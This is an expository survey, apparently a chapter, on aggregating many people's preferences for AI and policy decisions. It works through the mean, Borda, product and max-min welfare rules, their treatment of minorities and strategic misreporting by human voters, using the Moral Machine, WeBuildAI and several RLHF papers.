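The theorem describes an imaginary electorate in which everyone is a noisy copy of the average person, and real electorates can be very different. Suppose two residents have the weights (0.6, 0.4), a third has (0.2, 0.8), and they must choose between the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two of the three prefer (1, 0), so it wins under every rule mentioned above. But the mean weights are about (0.47, 0.53), which favour (0, 1), and so does about 53% of the imaginary electorate. The voting rules all select (0, 1) for this electorate only because averaging has already removed the two-to-one majority.

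In a real electorate, the rules may not pick the same winner. Fioravanti and colleagues give an example with eleven voters. Four rank A > B > C, two rank B > A > C, three rank B > C > A and two rank C > A > B. A beats each of the others head to head by 6 votes to 5, but B wins both the plurality vote and the Borda count.

The voting-theory defence therefore covers only step 4. In step 3, Noothigattu and colleagues would ideally have matched the mix of rankings that all the individual models produce, but they found no straightforward way to calculate the best match. They matched the average of people's utilities instead, and proved that the mean weights give the closest fit. This is the utilitarian sum from the earlier sections, with each person's scale set by how consistently they answered. Someone who rejects adding up utilities gets no reason from the theorem to accept the system.

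### How often averaging changes the winner

Noothigattu and colleagues measured how often the mean weights give the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models. They began with simulated voters whose ten weights varied randomly around a common centre. Agreement rose with the number of voters, reaching 93.9% of cases with five options and 96.2% with three.

For the real data, they compared the two methods on 3,000 test dilemmas. Counting over all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they picked voters at random and drew one ranking from each voter's model. The methods agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten.

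Averaging rarely changed the outcome in these tests, but they can't show whether the individual models were right, because both methods used the same models. A separate simulation with 20 voters suggests that the individual models are a bigger source of error than the averaging. With each voter's weights learned from 30 answers, the winner matched the true one in 84.3% of cases, and with 100 answers it matched in 92.4%. The Moral Machine had 14 answers per person and more than twice as many weights to learn.

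The tests also provide little evidence about how the system treats minorities. The simulated voters formed one cluster, with no separate group that could lose repeatedly. In the real dilemmas with two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, which a minority loses whenever the two sides disagree. A method that agrees with the majority 98.2% of the time may treat minorities just as badly as majority voting does.

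### Letting the models vote

A project in Pittsburgh used similar individual models but never averaged them to make decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to recipients such as food pantries. Staff used to choose the recipient of each donation, often for convenience, and 20% of recipients got 70% of donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends recipients through a vote among models of the people involved.

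The participants were staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers. They chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. Most answered 40 to 50 questions at first, and 13 of them later answered another 50 to 100. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each person's answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and choose whether that rule or the fitted utility should represent them.

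People do not always endorse the weights that fit their answers well. In *WeBuildAI*, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of participants' answers to 50 new questions, and the hand-written rules predicted 78%. Five of the 15 people who chose between the two still preferred their own rule. One of them preferred his rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles, not from case-by-case choices.

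When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which would be too slow for a car in an emergency but is fast enough for allocating food donations. A staff member then sees the top twelve and makes the final decision. In a test on past donations, the system distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making journeys longer.

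The Borda count avoids the problem of scale, because every ballot carries the same number of points however long the voter's weight vector is. But it reflects how strongly people feel only through the ranking. A ranking of two options shows nothing about strength of feeling, while a ranking of hundreds of recipients shows quite a lot, since someone who puts one recipient 5th and another 200th probably sees a big difference between them.

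Participants also decided how much each group should count. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three employees took part, so each had about 15 votes out of 100. The donors agreed that they should have the least say. The people affected chose these unequal weights openly, whereas in the Moral Machine system a person's influence depended on how consistently they answered.

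### Which rules withstand wrong predictions

The result of a vote among models depends on how accurately they predict people's rankings. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues, including several members of the Moral Machine and food donation teams, studied which voting rules give the same result with predicted rankings as with the true ones. They assume that a predicted ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Under this assumption, models often confuse neighbours in a ranking but rarely confuse a person's first choice with their last.

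The Borda count is provably robust to prediction errors. If one option's true average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that they reverse the two options' order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, no pair changed places at the three lowest noise levels. At higher levels, the chance of a reversal dropped quickly as the true gap widened.

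They prove that even large majorities can be reversed under a large family of rules that follow head-to-head majorities, including Kemeny's and Copeland's. Suppose 54% of voters rank recipient X first and Y second, while 46% rank Y first and X last among many recipients. If the models get one in ten of the close comparisons wrong but hardly any of the lopsided ones, only about 49% of the predicted votes favour X over Y. More voters don't help, because the errors mostly reverse the narrow preference of the 54% and so all push in the same direction.

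The Borda count picks Y in this example with or without the errors, because X gets no points from 46% of the voters. It overrules a true majority even when every prediction is perfect. The theorem shows that the Borda count reliably gives the same outcome despite prediction errors, but it doesn't show that this outcome is better. Kahng and colleagues say that the two results are not directly comparable, since the rules measure one option's lead over another differently.

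The mean rule should be robust for much the same reason as the Borda count. Both add up one number per person for each option, and a small error in someone's weights changes that number only slightly. In a head-to-head majority vote, each person counts as entirely for or against an option, so the same error can switch their whole vote. Kahng and colleagues warn that the averaging step in the Moral Machine system may lose a lot of accuracy, but the tests on its data don't support this, at least when the Borda count is the benchmark.

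The Borda count also treats minorities fairly well when there are many options. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares rules using the proportional veto core, a standard under which a group of voters can block a share of the options that matches its share of the electorate. Among the standard voting rules, the Borda count came closest to meeting this standard and plurality fell furthest short. With only two options, however, the Borda count always picks the majority's choice.

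### How often a minority gets its way

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, use a simple model to study how a minority fares under the mean rule. The population consists of a majority and a minority. Everyone within a group has the same weight vector, and both vectors have length 1. The groups face random pairs of options, and the difference between the two options is equally likely to point in any direction. Feffer and colleagues count how many of the disputed pairs, those on which the groups disagree, the mean rule decides in the minority's favor.

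How often two groups disagree depends on the angle between their weight vectors. A person prefers option x to option y if the difference x − y points less than 90 degrees away from their weight vector. In the plane containing the two groups' vectors, each group therefore approves of a half-circle of directions. If the vectors are θ degrees apart, one half-circle is the other turned by θ, and the groups disagree in the two wedges that belong to only one half-circle. Each wedge spans θ degrees, so together they cover 2θ of the 360 degrees, and the groups disagree on θ/180 of all pairs.

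The mean vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at an angle φ to the majority's. By the same argument, it disagrees with the majority on φ/180 of all pairs, and in each of those cases it sides with the minority. Therefore

minority's share of disputes = φ / θ

To find φ, put the majority's vector along the horizontal axis. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the mean vector reaches 1 − α + α cos θ horizontally and α sin θ vertically, so

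tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

For a minority of 30% at 90 degrees to the majority, tan φ is 0.3 / 0.7 and φ is 23.2 degrees. The minority wins 23.2 / 90 of the disputes, or about 26%. At other angles, the formula gives:

| Angle between the groups | Share of pairs in dispute | Angle from the majority to the mean | Disputes the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 30% |
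| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority's share is always below 30%, and it falls as the groups move further apart. This is because the tip of the mean vector lies 30% of the way along the straight line from the majority's tip to the minority's. The ends of that line are further from the origin than its middle, so the first 30% of the line covers less than 30% of the angle. When the groups are 180 degrees apart, the minority's vector shortens the majority's without changing its direction.

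If no weight is negative, two vectors can't be more than 90 degrees apart, so the worst rows of the table can't occur. In the heart study, the published averages and standard deviations suggest that two typical respondents were about 47 degrees apart. A 30% minority at that angle would win 29% of disputes, which is close to proportional. Very small minorities do relatively worse, but even at 90 degrees they win about 64% of their proportional share of disputes.

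The result also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If the 30% minority at 90 degrees had vectors 19% longer than the majority's, it would win exactly 30% of disputes. In the Moral Machine system, a minority could gain this advantage by answering more consistently than the majority, or lose influence by answering less consistently. Feffer and colleagues' figures apply to vectors scaled to unit length, not to the system Noothigattu and colleagues built.

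The result also depends on the assumption that every direction is equally likely. Real options tend to differ in only a few respects. If transplant policies mostly trade life years against distance, for example, a minority with unusual views on that trade-off might lose nearly every dispute, while a minority with unusual views on something else would rarely disagree with the majority. Feffer and colleagues argue that the underlying problem remains when preferences vary within a group, although they analyse only groups whose members all have the same preferences.

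### Exaggeration

Omar got the timetable he wanted by exaggerating his weights, and a second example shows how exaggeration can leave the group worse off. Suppose Leila weights punctuality and coverage at (0.6, 0.4), Tom weights them at (0.2, 0.8), and they must choose between plans with the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Leila reports | Tom reports | Mean | Choice | Leila's true utility | Tom's true utility |
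|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Tie | – | – |

Leila gets the plan she prefers by pretending to care only about punctuality. She gains 0.2 and Tom loses 0.6, so total utility falls from 1.2 to 0.8. The mean rule still maximises the sum of the reported utilities, but because Leila's report is false, this no longer maximises the actual total.

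Tom can exaggerate too, which produces a tie. If everyone in a larger group did this, each person would put all their weight on one objective, and the mean would reflect only how many people prefer each plan. The rule would then be a majority vote, and it would lose the information about how much people care, which is the main reason to average weights instead of counting votes.

Exaggerating is easy even when a program learns the weights from comparisons. Leila only has to always pick the option with better punctuality. Her answers would be consistent, so no consistency check could catch her.

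### When both groups report strategically

Feffer and colleagues analyse what happens when each group reports whatever weights will bring the mean closest to its true weights. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither group can bring the mean any closer by changing only its own report.

The majority has a decisive advantage, because it can cancel out anything the minority reports. Suppose the majority's true weights are (1, 0), the minority's are (0, 1) and the minority makes up 30%. If the minority reports (0, 1), the majority can report roughly (0.90, −0.43). The mean is then

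0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) ≈ (0.63, 0)

which points in exactly the majority's direction. Whenever the majority is not getting its way completely, it has a better report available. In any stable outcome, it must therefore be getting its way completely, and it wins every dispute.

The minority can turn the mean away from the majority's reported vector by at most the angle whose sine is α / (1 − α), or 25.4 degrees for a 30% minority. To turn it that far, the minority must report a vector at right angles to the resulting mean. In the example, the majority reports a vector turned 25.4 degrees from its true one, away from the minority's. Even the largest turn the minority can cause only brings the mean back to the majority's true direction. The minority's true vector is already at right angles to that direction, so lying wouldn't help.

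With a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists only if the groups are less than 154.6 degrees apart (180 minus 25.4). Beyond that, the majority's exaggerated vector goes past the point directly opposite the minority's true vector. The minority would then do better to pull the mean round the other way, the majority would have to exaggerate in the opposite direction, and the groups would keep reacting to each other.

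Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if they know the direction of the mean and the sizes of the groups. That is a lot to know, and one visitor out of 1.3 million has almost no influence on the mean. The threat is more realistic with 26 respondents, or when a lobby can recruit people to answer.

### What changes when weights can't be negative

The result that the majority wins everything doesn't carry over to the heart study, which allows only weights of zero or more. With a 30% minority, the two groups' reports in Feffer and colleagues' stable outcome are 90 + 25.4 = 115.4 degrees apart, but two vectors without negative weights can be at most 90 degrees apart. In the example, the majority needed a weight of −0.43 on coverage. If the lowest weight it can report is zero, it does best by reporting truthfully, the mean stays at (0.7, 0.3), and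 the minority keeps its 26% of disputes.

With two objectives and sum-to-one scaling, we can work out the result for any pair of groups. Suppose the 30% minority cares more about coverage than the majority does. The minority wants to raise the group's weight on coverage to its own true weight, and the majority wants to lower it to its own. If both exaggerate as much as they can, the majority reports 0 and the minority reports 1, so the group's weight is 0.3. Either side will exaggerate less if that is enough to reach its true weight. The group's weight on coverage is therefore the median of the majority's true weight, the minority's true weight and 0.3.

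| Majority's true weight on coverage | Minority's true weight | Group's weight, honest reports | Group's weight, strategic reports | Who wins the disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.5 | Majority wins all |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.3 | Each wins some |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 | Minority wins all |

In the last row, the majority reports 0, the minority reports about 0.67, and the group's weight is 0.2, which is exactly what the minority wants. The majority can't lower the weight further because it can't report less than zero. A stable outcome always exists here, and strategic reporting can help a minority as well as hurt it.

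With six objectives, the majority is weaker still. It can be sure of getting its true weights, whatever a 30% minority reports, only if each of those weights is at least 0.3. That is impossible, because the six weights must sum to 1. In the heart study, for example, the September average weight for the transplant rate of socio-economically disadvantaged patients was 0.07. Suppose 90% of respondents want exactly this weight and the other 10% report a weight of 1. The mean is then at least 0.10, even if everyone in the majority reports zero.

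A ban on negative weights protects minorities from being cancelled out, but it also lets a small, determined group raise the weight on a minor objective well above what most people want. Neither the Moral Machine system nor typical reward models for language models ban negative weights, so Feffer and colleagues' result is more relevant to them.

### Is a proportional share the right standard?

A utilitarian can reply that the mean rule is meant to maximize total utility, not to give each group proportional influence, and that counting disputes ignores how much is at stake in each. When the 30% minority is at 90 degrees to the majority, the mean sides with the minority exactly when each of its members would gain more than 7/3 times what each member of the majority would lose. The minority therefore loses most disputes but wins those where its stake is largest relative to the majority's.

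We can use Feffer and colleagues' model to calculate how much of its total stake in disputes the minority wins. When the two groups' weight vectors are 90 degrees apart, the minority's stake in a dispute is proportional to cos s, where s is the angle between its weight vector and the change it prefers, measured in the plane of the two groups' vectors. s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 90 degrees, and the minority wins when s is below 23.2 degrees. It therefore wins only 26% of disputes, but these account for sin 23.2°, or 39%, of its total stake. By the same method, it wins 46% of its total stake when the groups are 60 degrees apart.

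This is a strong reply when weights can't be negative, because the angle is then at most 90 degrees and a 30% minority gets more than 30% of what it has at stake. But the minority's share falls to 28% at 120 degrees and 11% at 150. When the groups are directly opposed, each dispute matters equally to everyone, and the minority loses all of them. A utilitarian has to accept this, since siding with the minority would lower total welfare every time. Many people would find it unfair that the same 30% never get their way, and some would prefer a random dictatorship, which would give them 30% of the decisions on average.

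The reply also assumes that weight vectors normalised to equal length measure what people have at stake, which their choices can't confirm. If disputes matter twice as much to the minority as its normalised weights suggest, the mean rule gives it too little influence even by utilitarian standards. Strategic reports weaken the argument further, because the mean can respond to strong preferences only if people report them honestly.

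Like those in the heart study, most Moral Machine respondents were judging a system rather than their own prospects, and it is hard to see why an opinion should count for less because it is further from the majority's. The complaint about proportionality is therefore stronger in these studies than in the bus example, where the timetable affects Ruth and Omar themselves.

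## Average, worst-off or product: learning several people's rewards under different welfare goals

A minority that keeps losing under the mean rule can object to averaging. Some proposals keep the average but limit how badly anyone may fare. Others learn everyone's weights as before but replace the average, usually with the utility of the worst-off person or the product of everyone's utilities. Both replacements favour people who would otherwise do badly, but unlike averaging, they can rank options differently depending on where each person's utility scale has its zero.

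### Three goals, three choices

Suppose Ruth cares only about punctuality, Omar only about coverage and Nadia only about seats. Each resident's utility for a timetable is then the timetable's score on the one objective they care about.

| | Ruth | Omar | Nadia | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable L | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| Timetable M | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.144 | 0.3 |
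| Timetable N | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.4 |

Utilitarian welfare is highest under L. The *max-min rule* chooses N, the option that gives the worst-off person the highest utility. *Leximin* does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. *Nash welfare*, the product of people's utilities, is highest under M.

When one person's utility rises and the others stay fixed, the product of their utilities rises by the same percentage. Raising Nadia's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising Ruth's from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by only an eighth. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training AI assistants, uses the square root of the user's welfare times the assistant's, which is zero if either welfare is zero.

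### Scales and zero points

| | Multiply one person's utilities by a positive number | Add a number to one person's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Product | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Worst-off | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

If we multiply Nadia's utilities by 1.5, every product also grows by half, so M still has the highest product. L still has the highest average. But the lowest utility is now 0.45 under M and 0.40 under N, so the max-min rule switches to M. It also switches to M if we use range scaling.

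Unlike the average, the max-min rule gives more influence to people with smaller utilities. If Nadia's utilities were a tenth as large, she would be the worst-off resident under every timetable, and the town would always choose her favourite. This is a problem with unscaled Bradley-Terry weights, which are close to zero for anyone who answers almost at random. If everyone's worst option counts as zero, the group may follow preferences that the data barely reveal.

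The product avoids the problem of scale but depends on where each person's zero is set. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities changes the three products to 3.97, 3.74 and 2.74, so L wins. When utilities are far from zero, equal gains are almost equal percentage gains, so the product behaves like the average. If we instead set Nadia's zero at 0.3, only N leaves all three residents above zero, so N wins. The product can therefore select any of the three timetables, depending on the zero points.

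In bargaining theory, a person's zero is what they get if the parties fail to agree. Where no such fallback exists, an analyst might use each person's worst available option. The zeros here are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and M wins because L and N each leave somebody at their zero. Adding a timetable with the profile (0.4, 0.4, 0), which is no better than N for anyone, lowers Nadia's zero to 0. L then beats M, with a product of 0.025 against 0.024. An option nobody would choose can therefore change which option wins, as it can under range scaling.

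### Why one weight vector is no longer enough

The average reduces the group's problem to maximising one weighted sum, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also points out. The product and max-min goals can't be reduced this way. Suppose Ruth and Omar must choose between the utility profiles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Both goals select the third, since the others leave someone with nothing. But under any weights that sum to one, the third profile scores 0.4 and one of the others scores at least 0.5, so no such weights select the third.

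If the town can mix options, for example by alternating timetables, the mixture with the highest product also maximises some weighted sum of utilities. To find the weights, divide each person's gain from a small change by their current utility. The sum of these ratios is the change in the logarithm of the product, so each person's weight is proportional to 1 / utility. These weights depend on the available options. If the possible mixtures run from (1, 0) to (0, 1), maximising the product gives (0.5, 0.5), and both residents count equally. If they run from (1, 0) to (0, 0.5), it gives (0.5, 0.25), and Omar counts twice as much as Ruth. The max-min rule gives (0.33, 0.33) in the second case, which also corresponds to double weight for Omar. An optimiser for either goal therefore has to keep everyone's weight vector.

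In return, the product guarantees minorities a proportional share. For any available mixture, the ratios of each person's utility to their utility under the product's choice sum to at most m, the number of people. This holds for the option that k people with the same preferences like best. Nobody's utility is negative, so these k people's ratios also sum to at most m, and each of them gets at least k/m of their maximum utility under the product's choice. A 30% minority therefore gets at least 30% of the most it could gain, which the mean rule doesn't guarantee. The max-min rule ignores group size, so one person with unusual preferences counts as much as a thousand who agree.

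### Learning a reward for each party

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much data each goal requires, assuming linear rewards and Bradley-Terry choices. In its motivating example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.9, and the other half values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. If everyone always picks the option they value more, the pooled answers show a tie between every pair, and a single reward model does not reflect that C suits everybody. The example relies on error-free answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model that the theorems assume, C would win about 59% of comparisons with A.

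Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear reward to each party's comparisons. The method assumes that all parties' weight vectors are combinations of r shared ingredients, so everybody's answers help to estimate those.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the true weights.
3. Score every policy under the least favourable weights in these regions. This keeps a policy from winning thanks to rewards that the data hardly cover.
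4. Choose the policy with the highest score for the average, the product or the worst-off party.

With n answers from each of M parties, d features and a failure probability of δ, the error in each party's reward is at most proportional to

√( r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ)) / (Mn) )

Learning each reward separately gives an error bound of √(d/n). With 768 features and five shared ingredients, the shared bound becomes smaller than this at about 170 parties, ignoring constants. Sharing therefore improves the bound only when there are many parties and few common ingredients.

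For all three goals, the shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most proportional to M times this error times a number that measures how well the data cover the relevant choices. For utilitarian welfare, defined here as a sum, the data need to cover only the best policy. For the other two goals, they must also cover each party's worst answers, because those set the zero points. Comparisons between fairly good answers may not show how bad the worst one is. For the product, Zhong and colleagues also prove that the chosen policy nearly satisfies Pareto.

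### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method for training language models to favour the worst-off group. The method first sorts people into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their answers and refitting each reward model to its members. During training, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

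In a small proof-of-concept experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for simulated users, 80% of whom preferred positive reviews and 20% short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences conflicted only mildly, since a review can easily be positive and short.

Their main experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing the users and judging the results. The table shows how often each of the two groups' preferences favoured the trained model over the original one:

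| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With a ten-to-one majority, single-reward training left the minority worse off than no training. But the max-min program was trained on equally sized groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The max-min program scored 0.8 to 8 percentage points higher than that row, on only 50 test prompts.

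The two papers also define the worst-off goal differently. Suppose users ask two questions equally often. One model gives Ruth's favourite answer to the first and Omar's to the second, so each of them scores 1 once and 0 once. Another model always gives a compromise worth 0.4 to both. Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's scores over all questions and then take the lowest average, so a model can make up for a low score on one question with a high score on another. By this measure the first model is better, with 0.5 against 0.4. Zhong and colleagues take the lowest score on each question and then average those, so the second model is better, with 0.4 against 0.

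Max-min training works less well when the worst-off group is also small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority sizes. Max-min training needed a minority of about 20% before that group did roughly as well as the majority, because a smaller group supplied too few answers to learn its reward. They added a layer that all groups' reward models share, similar to Zhong and colleagues' shared ingredients, and improved win rates by up to 20%.

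Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. Such a group tends to have weak preferences, so the result fits the concern about small utilities. Identifying this group takes many extra answers when two groups are nearly tied. Halving the gap between them makes the bound on that number 16 times larger.

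*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops the requirement that everyone receive the same compromise. Its algorithm uses one comparison per person to train a model that draws its answers from a different lottery for each group. The algorithm limits how far each group's welfare can fall short of the best fixed lottery, for all groups at once. The number of people needed grows slowly with the number of groups but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. A chatbot can use this approach because it can answer users differently, but a transplant network must still choose who receives each heart.

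### How an error passes through each goal

If each learned utility is off by at most ε, their average is also off by at most ε, as with the mean weights.

The same limit holds for the worst-off person. If the lowest true utility is v, everyone's learned utility is at least v − ε, and the person whose true utility is v has a learned utility of at most v + ε. The lowest learned utility is therefore within ε of v. Choosing the option with the highest learned minimum gives a true minimum at most 2ε below the best available, because the error can overstate the chosen option's minimum by ε and understate the best option's by ε.

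But independent errors don't cancel under this goal. If 26 people all have a true utility of 0.5 and normally distributed errors with a typical size of 0.05, the average of their learned utilities is typically off by 0.01, but the lowest is about 0.40. The max-min rule then favours the person whose utility was most underestimated.

The product is sensitive to percentage errors. An error of 0.05 changes a utility of 0.5 by 10%, but it could make a utility of 0.06 look like anything from 0.01 to 0.11. The m-th root of the product, the geometric mean, ranks options the same way and is on the same scale as the average. If Ruth and Omar have a utility of 1 and Nadia has 0, the geometric mean is 0. If the program mistakenly learns 0.05 for Nadia, the geometric mean rises to 0.37. With 25 people at 1 and one person at 0, the same mistake raises it from 0 to 0.89.

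Such errors can change which option is chosen. In the first table, M has a much larger product than L. But if the program learns 0.15 instead of 0.1 for Nadia's utility under L, and 0.25 instead of 0.3 under M, L has the larger product, 0.1215 to 0.12. Adding a constant to all utilities would make the product less sensitive to these errors, but also move the result towards the average.

Under leximin, an arbitrarily small error can have large consequences. Suppose one timetable gives Nadia, Ruth and Omar utilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Leximin selects the first. If the program learns 0.400001 for Nadia's utility under the second, leximin selects that one instead, and Ruth and Omar each lose 0.4 although Nadia gains nothing. A tiny error can also change which option has the highest average, but only when the averages are nearly equal, so hardly any average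 welfare is lost. Treating small differences as ties would help leximin, but it can create cycles in which the group prefers a first option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first.

### Whom to ask more questions

With a fixed number of questions, learning one person's preferences more precisely means learning someone else's less precisely. The heart study set the same target error for every respondent. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same family of welfare goals to decide how to distribute accuracy among people.

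In their set-up, an AI model predicts how each person would answer every comparison, and developers can replace a limited share of the predictions with true answers. A person's accuracy is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. The program repeatedly picks the question with the largest gain in welfare, which is roughly

expected reduction in error × person's priority × (person's accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

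With ρ = 1 the last factor disappears, and if priorities are equal, the goal is average accuracy. Lower values of ρ favour people whom the labels represent badly, and very negative values approach the max-min rule. At ρ = −5, someone with an accuracy of 0.75 gets 1.6 times the weight of someone at 0.85. The answers aren't available in advance, so the program estimates the errors from three larger models' predictions. Ding and colleagues prove that picking questions one at a time in this way maximises the estimated welfare.

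They tested the method on synthetic personas from four regions, with true answers for 20% of the comparisons and a randomly chosen tenth of the personas as a target group. The accuracy of the labels for the African personas was:

| | All personas | Worst-represented tenth | Target tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true answers | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Random questions | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| Equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
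| Double priority for target, ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The last row helps the target group but slightly hurts the worst-represented tenth. With equal priorities, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised that tenth's accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points across the four regions. Doubling the target group's priority at ρ = 1 raised its accuracy by 9 to 10 points and gave a tenth of the personas more than a third of the questions.

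Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the labels. With the settings in the last row, the 20% of true answers produced 75 to 86% of the improvement in average accuracy that a full set would have produced. The welfare goal hardly mattered after this training. In the two regions where they compared four settings, each measure varied by at most 0.13 points for personas in the training data, while the method beat random questions by at least 0.37 points. Finding the AI model's likely mistakes mattered more than deciding whose mistakes to correct first. Real people may differ more than these personas in how well an AI model predicts them, in which case the goal would matter more.

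### Which compromises people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked US adults to pick the "best compromise" between three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, and the second has the larger product.

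When the sum and the product ranked the options differently, most participants chose the option with the higher product. With a bar chart whose areas represented the sum, 165 of 216 answers matched the product and 26 matched the sum. Without a chart, 116 matched the product and 37 matched the sum. Many people seem to have struggled with the bare numbers, since only 56 of 132 answers given without a chart were right when the sum and the product agreed. Participants also preferred the option with the highest product to the max-min option when the two differed.

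This is good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for multiplying utilities. If the first $50 matters more to a patient than the next $50, a utilitarian who adds up well-being could also choose $51 for everyone. The product's choice also depends on the zero point, and would favour the unequal proposal if each group's zero were $30 lower. The word "compromise" may also have steered participants towards even splits.

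In practice, the goals sometimes agree. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bakker and colleagues in which utilitarian, Nash and leximin goals led to similar ratings, even from the most dissatisfied participants. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product led to different choices in about 17% of randomly generated scenarios, but in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine data.

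## When people misreport: the median in place of the mean

The methods so far rely on honest answers, whether the goal is the highest average, the highest product or the best result for the worst-off person. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse what happens to RLHF when the people comparing answers (the labellers) lie to get a model they prefer. They propose replacing the mean with the median, which is much harder to shift by exaggerating.

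### How much damage one person can do

Suppose eleven residents compare two bus plans. Ten of them care only about punctuality, each with a weight of 0.1, and the eleventh, Victor, cares only about night buses, with a weight of 1.

| | Punctuality | Night buses | Green buses | Total, honest reports | Total, after Victor lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

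If Victor claims to care only about green buses, with a weight of 1, plan B wins. He gains 0.1, and the true total falls from 0.98 to 0.10. Overstating his interest in night buses wouldn't have worked, because plan B has so few of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar example to show that one liar can destroy almost all the welfare under the utilitarian method of Zhong and colleagues.

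The example depends on unequal scales, since Victor's weight vector is ten times as long as anyone else's. If everyone's vector had length 1, plan A would beat plan B by 9.8 to 0.99 despite the lie. Two vectors of length 1 with no negative weights are at most √2 apart, so one liar among m people can move the mean by at most √2/m. With 26 respondents that is 0.054, about as much as the heart study's permitted measurement error. The resulting regret is at most 0.054 times the distance between the two options' profiles. Normalisation limits the harm one liar can do, but the limit rises in proportion to the number of liars.

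People can also manipulate the max-min rule. Ana has the weights (1, 0) and Ben (0.5, 0.5), and they must choose between the profiles (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0). The rule selects the first, which gives each of them 0.5, because Ben would get only 0.375 from the second. If Ana reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from the first profile, so the rule selects the second and her true utility rises to 0.75.

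### Why strategyproof methods can do badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible welfare. Their proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which is about voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If people can have any ranking and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins.

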